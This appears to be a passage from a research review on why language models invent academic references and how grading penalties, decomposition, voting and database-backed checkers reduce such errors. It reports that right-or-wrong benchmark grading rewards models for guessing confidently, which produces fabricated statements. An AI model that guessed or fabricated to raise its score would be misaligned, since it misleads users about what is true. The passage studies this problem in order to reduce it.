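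Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 out of 100 questions. One declines the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets three of them right, and scores 73, so it ranks higher despite making 27 false statements. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined graded in this way. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers on a scale. Kalai and colleagues suspect that even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score below a fairly good answer containing a hallucination.

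They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in the instructions and subtracting t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The 2025 paper gives 2, which doesn't match its formula. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should decline. With a 90% chance, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so it should answer. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. At t = 0 there is no penalty, as in ordinary right-or-wrong grading. With t = 0.75, the model that guessed would score 73 − 81 = −8, and the one that declined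 would score 70.

The illustrative check used earlier would keep 426 of GPT-4's 532 real titles and 94 of its 468 fabricated ones. With one point per real title and no penalty for fabricated ones, checking would lower the score from 532 to 426. With a penalty of three points per fabricated title, it would raise the score from −872 to 144. Right-or-wrong grading therefore rewards a model for not using its ability to recognise invented titles, even when that ability is fairly good.

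A yes-or-no question about whether a paper exists doesn't create this problem, because "no" can earn the point. Training for such scores would reward models for using evidence that a reference is false when they judge it, but for ignoring that evidence when they write one. This would produce the asymmetry even if the model had the same information in both cases.

Kalai and colleagues didn't train a model under each rule to see whether the number of invented references changed, so this remains an argument from incentives. The incentive is also weaker for citations than for multiple-choice questions. A blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, whereas a guessed citation is almost never right and scores close to nothing. A wrong citation isn't penalised, but developers who wanted a model to decline such requests would lose few points. These benchmarks more plausibly lead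 to invented references through a general habit of guessing that models learn on other kinds of question.

Penalising wrong answers is an old idea, used in some school and university entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the penalty, and that developers should apply it to the established benchmarks instead of creating more specialised tests of hallucination. Their argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). In that version, they call tests with a stated penalty "open rubric" evaluations, which can also measure whether a model abstains more when the penalty for mistakes is higher.

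### Whether stricter demands cause more invention

Users also apply pressure by specifying how many references they want or how recent they should be. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* compares five kinds of prompt on the same 144 questions from six academic areas. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with five citations. The second added a range of publication years, and the third asked for a literature survey with eight citations. The fourth told the model not to claim access to memorised training documents, and the fifth combined all these demands. Four models answered without search, producing 17,443 citations.

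Software compared each citation with Crossref and Semantic Scholar and classified it as existing, fabricated or unresolved. The table shows the percentage classified as existing.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, five citations | 38.1 | 23.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Limited range of years | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Survey, eight citations | 47.5 | 20.3 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
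| No claims about training documents | 34.9 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 7.8 |
| All demands combined | 10.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Between 36% and 61% of citations were unresolved, so the citations not confirmed to exist weren't all fabrications. A person checked 35 of the unresolved ones and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 existed, but could not classify the other 15. The clear fabrications followed a similar pattern to the existing citations. For Claude Sonnet, clear fabrications rose from 15.7% with the basic prompt to 34.7% when the prompt limited the range of years.

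The researchers gave every model the same questions under each prompt, so the prompts caused the differences. The date limit made the request stricter, but it also asked for recent papers, which models know least well, because every range ended in 2025 and the median range covered five years. Naser also got worse results when he asked simply for recent papers, with no range of years. A range ending in 2005 would have helped to separate the effect of strictness from that of recency.

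At most 2.7% of the models' citations fell outside the required date range. A model can satisfy a date limit by writing a suitable year, and it then has to supply a title and authors to match. Commitment would predict this low rate, although the experiment didn't vary the order in which models wrote the year, title and authors.

Asking for more references had no consistent effect. When the prompt asked for a survey with eight citations, a larger share of Claude Sonnet's citations were real, and the number of real citations per question doubled from about 1.9 to 3.8. Claude could evidently recall more papers than it had cited under the basic prompt. Qwen's number of real citations fell from about 0.4 to 0.1. The survey prompts also asked for the literature in three or four categories, which may have contributed to Claude's increase by reminding it of different groups of papers.

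Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, ran a smaller experiment on newer systems. They had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write a total of 36 academic-style documents, and checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had higher rates of invalid or inconsistent references. Prompts without such requirements more often produced unsupported claims about concepts than fabricated citations. The documents were split across four systems and several kinds of prompt, so each combination must rest on a handful of texts.

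Both experiments suggest that demanding prompts can make models invent more citations, but the evidence is much better for requests for recent papers than for strictness in general. Davis and Mahmoud's result is also a reason not to assume that fewer fabricated citations mean fewer errors, since a model that isn't asked for sources can make the same false claim without citing one.

### An option to decline

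According to the researchers' descriptions, none of the five prompts in the larger experiment gave the model a way to decline. If pressure to answer is the main cause of invented citations, giving it that option should prevent most of them.

The attempts so far are not encouraging, though none was a clean test. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but they still cited doubtful ones. Claude Opus 4.8 often refused to answer in the 26-model test, yet still invented references. An experiment for the *Nature* paper, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models with different instructions about when to abstain. It isolates the effect of the instructions much better, but it tests single facts instead of references.

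An option to decline helps only to the extent that a model's doubts match its errors. If GPT-4 had declined exactly the titles that the illustrative check rejects, its remaining fabrications would be ones it couldn't recognise. That would have largely removed the asymmetry, but not most of the inventions. Models with search still need the option to decline. Kalai and colleagues point out that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, a model whose search finds nothing can still improve its expected score by guessing.

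### A pause before answering

Thinking step by step nearly eliminated GPT-4's errors in the snowballing experiment, but Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning hardly changed factual recall. Kalai and colleagues illustrate both results with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, whereas DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, wrongly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". But when they asked for the title of Kalai's dissertation, R1 invented "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" and placed it at Harvard in 2005. The real dissertation is *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning*, from Carnegie Mellon in 2001.

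*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two studies in which reasoning models hallucinated more than other models on tests that included short factual questions. Two other studies found that reasoning models had more trouble recognising and declining unanswerable questions. These results predate the current generation of models. Reasoning models also differ from others in their post-training, so the results don't show that reasoning before answering caused the errors.

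A model also continues from the text of its own reasoning. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models reflected on a false claim during a long chain of reasoning, they often became more confident in it. *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) examined the internal activity of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that later steps drew on earlier false ones, which made the earlier errors hard to correct. Some steps replaced correct reasoning with an error.

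Reasoning before answering could still help if the model used it to propose a reference, judge it and drop it when in doubt. But Zhang and colleagues got their high recognition rates by asking about each claim in a new session, where the model could not see its original answer. A model that checks an invented reference while reasoning still has the title, and anything it has written to support it, in its context.

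## What splitting a task into checked steps does to errors

Zhang and colleagues asked a model about each of its claims in a new session. This is a form of decomposition, which means splitting a task or text into smaller parts that a model does or checks separately. How much decomposition reduces errors depends on how good the checks are and on whether the model could get each part right.

### Where to split

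Developers can split the work before the model starts. For a literature review, the software might have the model list the questions the review must cover and then answer them one at a time. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns everyday requests into ordered lists of subtasks in this way. Each subtask gives the model a smaller goal, while the software keeps the original request as the overall aim. This makes each part easier, but splitting the work doesn't itself check the model's answers.

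Software can also split a finished text into claims and check each one. This may find an invented reference, but by then the model may have written a paragraph about the reference's supposed findings.

The remaining option is to check each step before the next begins. If a check rejects an invented title, the model does not supply authors for it, which should prevent the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues described.

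Stopping to reason before every step isn't always worthwhile. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents that carry out long tasks, describes a study of well-defined data tasks in which planning everything first, and replanning only when necessary, was as accurate as reasoning afresh before every action and used a third to a half as many tokens. But the survey also notes that a plan made at the start works only if conditions stay predictable.

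### The arithmetic of checking and retrying

Without checks, the chance of completing a task correctly is the product of the chances of getting each step right. A model that makes an error in 1% of steps completes 100 steps correctly in 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of runs. With a 20% error rate, it completes ten steps correctly in 11% of runs.

Now suppose that software checks each step and has the model try again whenever the check rejects the result. Let e be the model's error rate on a step, c the share of errors that the check catches, and f its false-rejection rate. Of all attempts, e(1−c) are wrong but pass, and (1−e)(1−f) are right and pass. The error rate among accepted steps is therefore:

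e(1−c) / [e(1−c) + (1−e)(1−f)]

Suppose a model gets each step wrong 20% of the time, and a check catches 80% of wrong steps but also rejects 10% of correct ones. If the model retries each step until it passes the check, 5.3% of accepted steps are wrong (0.04/0.76). The chance of getting ten steps right rises from 11% to 58%, and each step takes 1.3 attempts on average.

The check multiplies the odds of an error by (1−c)/(1−f), which is 0.22 here. It helps whenever c is greater than f. A second check of the same quality, with independent mistakes, would multiply the odds by 0.22 again, lowering the step error to 1.2% and raising ten-step success to 88%.

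Retrying also changes which judge is preferable. In the citation benchmark by Kim and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught far more faulty entries than Gemini 2.5 Pro but also rejected most of the real ones. At the measured rates, if 20% of references were faulty before checking, 6.9% of those DeepSeek accepted would be faulty, compared with 12.1% for Gemini. DeepSeek's false rejections would require extra attempts, about four per reference, but no real references would be permanently lost as long as the model could keep producing them.

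These calculations assume that errors are independent, that a retry can succeed, and that the parts cover the whole task. Any of these assumptions can fail for citations.

### Errors that the checker shares

Suppose a quarter of the model's errors always pass because the checker shares the writer's false memory. Out of 100 attempts, 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and 5 of the wrong ones pass every check. Even if the checks caught the other 15 and never rejected a correct step, 5 of the 85 accepted steps, or 5.9%, would be wrong. A ten-step task would then succeed at most 55% of the time, however many checks the developers added.

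Adding more checks can raise the error rate. If a step must pass every check, and each check catches 80% of the errors that are not shared but rejects 10% of correct steps, the error rate among accepted steps is 10% with one check and about 8% with two or three. With ten checks it rises to 15%, because the checks reject most of the correct steps while the shared errors still pass. Accepting any step that most checks pass avoids this rise, but the error rate still can't fall below 5.9%.

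*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on two large sets of benchmark results and found that when two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. The rate was 97% for two closely related Llama models, and 99.87% for a Google model and one from the company Writer that had no publicly stated connection. More accurate models also tended to agree more on their errors, so using the two best models as writer and checker may give a less independent check than developers expect.

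On some questions, almost every model gives the same false answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. On one of these, all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine, and on six others, 36 did. Agreement that strong could also mean that the answer key was wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. If the 15 models had made independent errors and each had been right 75% of the time, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

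At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper takes as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. That may overstate what they know, because if each question had four options, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7% of the time.

All three studies measured which answers models chose, not whether one model would approve a citation that another had invented, although the basketball test by Davidson and colleagues found shared errors in verdicts too. Shared errors are mainly a problem for closed-book verification. A Crossref lookup doesn't depend on any model's memory, so it can expose an invented title that several models would accept as familiar.

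### Facts that no retry can supply

If a model has learned no suitable paper on a topic, every attempt is wrong (e = 1), and the formula gives an error rate of 100% among accepted steps, whatever the value of c. A check that catches 80% of errors would, on average, accept an invented citation on the fifth attempt.

An average error rate can hide such cases. Suppose a model has a 20% error rate because it always gets eight references out of ten right and never gets the other two. With the same check as before and unlimited retries, the software eventually accepts an answer for all ten, but two are still wrong, so checking has not reduced the error rate.

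The outcome is better if the software leaves a gap after one rejection. On average it would then accept 7.2 real references and 0.4 invented ones, so the error rate would again be 5.3%, but 2.4 references would be missing. If it allowed three attempts, it would accept nearly all eight real references but also about one invented one, for an error rate of 11%. In this case, the check helps only because the software leaves gaps, and retrying gradually removes that benefit.

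Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found this pattern in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write programs until one passed a benchmark's standard tests, then ran far more thorough tests on the programs that passed. As the number of attempts grew, more of the accepted programs were faulty. The models had solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

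If a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models examined in detail. If the harm was great enough, it was better not to try at all. Weaker models also produced more faulty programs that passed the checks, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. The models are now old, but the same arithmetic limits what retries can achieve with any checker that sometimes accepts errors, unless the model writing the programs or text improves.

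### Correct parts that make a wrong whole

Splitting a task into steps can also leave out something the task needs. A checker that looks up a reference's title, authors and journal separately may find that all of them exist, although no paper combines them. Five papers may each pass a check for existence and still not support the paragraph that cites them. If the steps omit something essential in 5% of tasks, checking those steps cannot raise the success rate above 95%.

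### A million steps without an error

The strongest result in favour of decomposition is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

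The researchers gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt contained the rules, the previous move, the position of every disk and a strategy. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move hadn't involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that left it where it was. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call.

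No judge assessed the moves. The software asked for the same move several times and accepted the first answer to get k more votes than any other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, accepting an answer once it leads by three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 steps correctly. A lead of four votes raises that to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

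Voting reduces errors only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one to get each vote. If its chance is 40%, it wins 23% of the time when the winner needs a lead of three votes, and less than 2% when the winner needs a lead of ten, so more voting makes the error more likely.

GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was low enough that a lead of three votes was sufficient to accept an answer. The software also discarded any answer that was over 750 tokens long or in the wrong format, which the researchers call red-flagging. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. The system then solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

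It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. The short answer printed in the paper has 256 tokens, so the model probably wrote more than 800 million tokens. The researchers estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models they considered. They acknowledge that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether language models could carry out very long tasks.

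Even here, errors weren't fully independent. The first two answers were both wrong on well over the one or two moves expected by chance, until red-flagging removed some of these cases. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the two wrong answers that the paper prints, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position differently each time, so the software counted the answers as separate candidates and split the votes for that move between them.

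### A shorter puzzle with harder steps

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested the same voting rule on Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, red and blue checkers swap sides along a single row by sliding into an empty cell or jumping over one checker of the other colour. With 13 checkers of each colour, the solution takes only 195 moves. The prompts again included a strategy.

The models made almost no errors on most moves, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few. They usually chose the right move but miscounted a long row of identical checkers when writing out the new position. Repeating the question produced the same mistake, so the wrong answer won the vote.

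In LEAD, Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, the model first proposes the next move several times. If its answers differ, it writes out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one. The software discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made and takes a vote among the rest. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle.

| Model | Checkers of each colour | One answer per move (%) | Voting on each move (%) | LEAD (%) |
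|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0 | 0 | 76 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 | 0 | 100 | 84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 16 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

With voting, GPT-5.2 nearly always solved the puzzle with 16 checkers of each colour but never the shorter one with 15, because one hard move mattered more than the total number of moves. On the hardest move of the shorter puzzle, the model was right half the time when it started from that position and every time when it started two moves earlier. Starting from a different position gave it a chance to avoid the error, but asking the same question again did not.

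LEAD uses a lot of tokens. With 13 checkers of each colour, o4-mini used about 7 million per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. In the hardest tests of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3, the initial answers often agreed on a wrong move, so LEAD accepted it without looking ahead. Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the initial votes to 70 to avoid this.

They also found that different models had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group of models might do better than one model voting over its own repeated answers. This differs from multiple-choice questions, where models shared errors. Whether a model miscounts checkers may depend on the details of that model, while models trained on similar text can learn the same false fact.

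In a preliminary test without a supplied plan, Meyerson and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones, and used voting to choose among the proposed splits and answers. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), published by Cognizant, where most of the researchers work, describes the Hanoi result as "flawless execution of a known plan" and names idea generation and planning as the next step.

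### Why recalling a reference is a different kind of step

As with sudoku, the prompts for multiplication and both puzzles contain everything needed to work out the answer, while a request for a paper contains only the topic. Splitting a request for five papers into five requests, or a reference into title, authors and year, adds no information about which papers exist.

Voting wouldn't have corrected GPT-4's attribution of an invented textbook to Hillier and Lieberman either, since the model gave the same answer every time. Voting is also difficult to apply to an open request for a paper, because many answers are right. A model that knows a field well might name a different real paper each time, so no answer would get more votes than the others.

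Some parts of the work can be made more like a move in the Hanoi puzzle. "Who wrote this paper?" has one right answer, so votes on it can be counted, although the model still has to answer from memory. If software first retrieves the paper's Crossref record, the model only has to compare the authors in the record with those in the reference.

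## Whether checked subtasks reduce hallucination in practice

In Chain-of-Verification, a language model drafts an answer, checks the facts in it one at a time and then rewrites it. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested this procedure on Meta's Llama 65B, without any search, in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*. That model is long out of date, so the scores are only of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it compares several versions of the procedure, which helps to show which part reduces errors.

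### Drafting, questioning and revising

The study's main example is a request for politicians born in New York City. The procedure has four steps, and the same model carries out all of them:

1. The model drafts a list, which wrongly includes Hillary Clinton.
2. It reads the request and the draft and writes questions that would test the facts, such as where Clinton was born.
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that does not contain the draft. For Clinton, it answers Chicago.
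4. It reads the draft, the questions and the answers, and writes a new list without her.

Dhuliawala and colleagues hid the draft in the third step because a model tends to repeat its own false statement when that statement is in its context. To test whether hiding the draft mattered, they ran another version in which the model wrote the questions and answers with the draft in its context. They also tried adding a prompt for each question that told the model to compare its answer with the draft and note any conflict. The table gives the results for short biographies. FActScore is the percentage of a text's claims that an outside source supports.

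| Version | FActScore | Claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
| Questions answered with the draft in view | 60.8 | 12.8 |
| Questions answered in separate prompts | 63.7 | 11.7 |
| Separate prompts, then an explicit comparison | 71.4 | 12.3 |

Hiding the draft and separating the questions added 2.9 points. The explicit comparison added 7.7, more than either of the other changes. Multiplying the scores by the number of claims suggests that the full procedure cut unsupported claims from about 7.3 to 3.5 per biography, while supported claims fell only from about 9.3 to 8.8.

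Part of this gain may come from extra computation. The full procedure runs the model many more times than writing a single draft does, and the main comparisons didn't include a baseline that used the same amount of computation, such as writing several biographies and choosing one. This objection applies less to the gain from hiding the draft, because the model wrote questions and answers whether or not the draft was hidden.

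The drawbacks of checking were greater on lists. For 56 requests such as politicians born in Boston, the best version cut the average number of wrong names by 77%, from 2.95 to 0.68, but also cut the average number of right names by 36%, from 0.59 to 0.38. Most of the final lists therefore contained no right names. On 418 questions with several short answers each, checking led to more of the right answers and fewer wrong ones, so revision can add right answers as well as delete wrong ones.

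Dhuliawala and colleagues also report that only about 17% of the names on the original lists were right, while the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. They take this as a sign that a model can often identify a wrong item when asked about it separately. But listing names requires going from a city to the people born there, while each question goes from a person to a birthplace. The reversal curse that Berglund and colleagues described may account for part of the difference.

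The study offers little evidence for preferring open questions to yes-or-no questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues compared the two on 55 requests for lists, such as orchids found only in Vietnam. When the model answered in separate prompts, 22% of the final items were right with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions. The final lists had about two items each, so the difference is only three or four items in total. When the prompt included the draft, both kinds of question gave 15%. The researchers also describe cases in which ChatGPT agreed with whatever fact a yes-or-no question contained, which would be a good reason to prefer open questions. For invented references, though, Agrawal and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT who wrote a reference worked better than asking whether it existed, while with GPT-4 the choice made almost no difference.

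Chain-of-Verification takes all its answers from the model's weights, so it can't correct an error that the model repeats when asked separately. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes this point about specialised fields such as engineering and adds a document search to the procedure. The biography test had already given some support for adding a search. PerplexityAI, a product that searches before it answers, scored only 61.6 overall but did better than Chain-of-Verification on the rarest facts, and references to obscure papers are also rare facts.

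### Scoring a text claim by claim

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023. A language model splits a text into short claims that each state one fact, and a checker compares each claim with passages retrieved from a reference source, usually Wikipedia. The score is then:

FActScore = number of supported claims / number of all claims

The sentence "Fader, Hardie and Lee published a paper on iso-value curves in the *Journal of Marketing Research* in 2010" contains at least three claims, about who wrote the paper, where it appeared and when. The date is false, since the paper came out in 2005, so the sentence scores 67%. A checker that judged the sentence as a whole would call it false without identifying the error.

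The score doesn't penalise a text for leaving things out, so a biography consisting of one true claim would get 100%. It also gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong year lowers the score as much as an invented study.

*CREDENCE* (2026) describes SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which works similarly but searches Google for evidence on each claim. Both methods measure hallucination but reduce it only if somebody removes or corrects the claims that fail. Both also split text into claims and look them up, so their success as measures doesn't show how much the splitting contributes.

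### When splitting makes checking worse

By 2024, some studies had found that splitting claims into parts improved fact-checking, while others had found that it made it worse. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tried to explain these conflicting results in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, which *CREDENCE* cites as evidence that cutting claims into very small pieces can do harm.

*MiniCheck* (2024) tested the effect of splitting claims separately from that of looking up evidence. Fact-checking models received the same document with either a whole claim or the claim split into smaller ones, typically two to four. A split claim counted as supported only if the document supported every part. GPT-4 did about equally well either way, while splitting sometimes helped and sometimes hurt smaller, specialised models. Splitting also took two to four times as much computation, so any benefit could have come from the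 extra computation rather than the splitting itself.

Requiring every part to pass also gives a checker more chances to reject a true claim. If it wrongly rejects 5% of true parts, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects about 19% of true four-part claims.

Some splits lose the context that a checker needs. Suppose a text describes the Fader paper and continues, "It uses iso-value curves." If the splitter copies that sentence unchanged, the checker cannot determine what "it" refers to. *VetScore* (2026), which presents a fact-checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 splits, 11 of which had problems. Five slightly changed the meaning, three left a claim partly unsplit, two contained an unexplained pronoun or similar reference, and one produced an uninformative claim. Repairing these by hand changed the scores only a little, so splitting may be a minor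 source of error when the splitter is good.

There is often no single correct way to split a sentence into claims. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) found that ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, with ChatGPT usually producing more. Smaller claims aren't always easier to judge. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that some checkers, including one built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, did not do best on claims of the size that FActScore's method produces. Claims that are too large can also be misjudged. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was accepting a claim with several parts because the evidence supported some of them.

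The evidence given to the checker may matter more than the size of the pieces. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) compared checking each part of a claim against evidence chosen for that part with checking every part against the same evidence, chosen for the whole claim. Splitting the claim improved results only when each part had its own evidence. With shared evidence, on two of the datasets, one of them about COVID-19, splitting did no better than checking the whole claim. This would explain some of the earlier disagreement, because studies that searched separately for each part were changing the evidence as well as the claim.

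References suit this kind of checking better than most sentences because they are already divided into parts, and a database record has a matching field for nearly every part.

### Search against a fixed procedure

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps general models check references, and whether a fixed series of steps helps further. They took 982 physics references and had GPT-4o-mini alter about two-thirds of them. Some alterations were small, such as a wrong year or author, while others made the reference cite a paper that doesn't exist. A verifier had to classify each reference as exact, minor error or major error.

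Their system, CiteCheck, first looks for the closest real paper in arXiv, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and searches the web if these fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the reference with the record found and gives a score from 0 to 10. Software turns the score into a category, using cut-offs the researchers chose on a separate set of 190 references. If an identifier leads to a real paper with a very different title, Claude checks the reference again.

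CiteCheck reached a macro-F1 of 88.7 on the remaining 792 references. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the three categories, so each category counts equally. The same test gave these scores for models that judged the references directly:

| Model | No search | With search | With search and 27 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.7 | 73.1 | 77.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.7 | 81.2 | 82.9 |
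| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.1 | 78.3 | 79.3 |

Search alone added 10 to 23 points. CiteCheck's procedure added another 7.5 points for the same Claude model, so search helped more than the arrangement of the steps did.

Khajavi and colleagues also removed parts of their system. Without the second check by Claude, its score fell to 84.7. Without web search, it fell to 81.7, about what Claude achieved by searching on its own. So the four scholarly databases and separate comparison step gave no clear advantage over Claude's own search until the system could search the web too. The researchers warn that they didn't compare databases with web search while keeping everything else the same. CiteCheck's cut-offs may also have helped, since they were fitted to labelled references from the same benchmark.

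Some of the supposedly correct references may contain errors. One that the researchers print as an example has the year 2009 but an arXiv identifier from October 2001. A strict verifier would lose points for noticing such errors. Such errors would mainly affect the distinction between exact references and those with minor errors, which was also the hardest distinction for every verifier.

### Matching a reference field by field

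Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, divided the work into smaller steps. Their system, CiteTracer, extracts the title, authors, venue, year and other fields from a reference. It looks for matching records in a store of previously verified papers, then follows any link in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it finds enough evidence that the reference is correct.

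Fixed rules compare each field of a reference with the records, allowing for differences such as capital letters or a known abbreviation of a journal's name. If every field matches, no language model needs to judge the reference. Otherwise, a model examines the differences and passes the case to one of three judges: one for references that are probably correct, one for those that look false, and one for those that the evidence can't settle.

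Li and colleagues tested CiteTracer on 2,450 references made from real records, some unchanged and some deliberately altered. It put 97.55% in the correct category (real, uncertain or hallucinated) and identified the exact kind of error or match in 97.1%. It accepted only 2 of 1,156 hallucinated references as real, and labelled 3.3% of the real ones as hallucinated. When the system had to read the references from a PDF, the share of real references labelled as hallucinated rose to 6.8%. Extracting the text is also a subtask, and extraction errors look like errors in the reference.

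GPT-5.5 did nearly as well at separating real references from hallucinated ones. It caught 96.7% of the hallucinated references and labelled 5.9% of the real ones as hallucinated. Its overall accuracy was only about 88%, mainly because it seldom used the uncertain category. Most of the 271 entries that belonged in that category contain a detail, such as a page number, that the researchers had invented but no database could contradict. GPT-5.5 labelled 174 of the 271 as hallucinated, which was arguably correct for those with invented details, though it had no record to prove it.

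Li and colleagues tested the division of labour separately from the lookup by keeping the retrieved evidence the same and replacing the three specialised judges with a general one. The F1 score for the uncertain category, which makes up 11% of the test, fell from 95.8 to 20.8. This is strong evidence that dividing up the judgment helped with that category, though the specialised judges may have benefited from fuller instructions about what counts as uncertain as well as from having a narrower task. Removing either the web search or the scholarly sources also made the results considerably worse.

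The researchers then ran CiteTracer on 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences rejected for containing them. It labelled 929 (97.1%) as hallucinated and the other 28 as uncertain. The set contained no genuine references, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The false-rejection rates come only from the synthetic test, whose real references Li and colleagues took from databases that CiteTracer searches. Authors also cite reports, theses and old books that those databases lack.

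### Synthetic tests and references from real papers

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error on references from real papers. Its synthetic set has 3,586 real references and 2,500 altered ones, and its second set, collected from papers and preprints, has 2,889 correct references and 467 faulty ones. The study's own system extracts a reference's fields, checks its memory for an earlier verdict, searches the web and then scholarly sources, and uses Gemini 3 Flash to compare the results with the reference. The percentages below are calculated from the study's counts.

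| Verifier | Synthetic: faulty caught | Synthetic: real rejected | From papers: faulty caught | From papers: real rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1 | 3.8 | 95.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4 | 0.0 | 78.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2 | 14.2 | 75.2 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 93.8 | 74.7 | 26.2 |
| GPTZero | 72.4 | 17.4 | 72.4 | 47.0 |

Shi and colleagues consider the two sets consistent, partly because GPTZero caught the same share of faulty references in both. But the rates at which verifiers rejected real references differed widely between the sets. GPT-5.2 rejected none of the real references in the synthetic set and nearly half of those from papers. Claude's rate fell from 94% in the synthetic set to 26% in the set from papers, while GPTZero's nearly tripled. References in papers are often incomplete or oddly formatted, whereas the synthetic set began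 with clean database entries. High scores on synthetic references, including those of CiteTracer and CiteCheck, may therefore be a poor guide to how many genuine references a verifier would reject in use.

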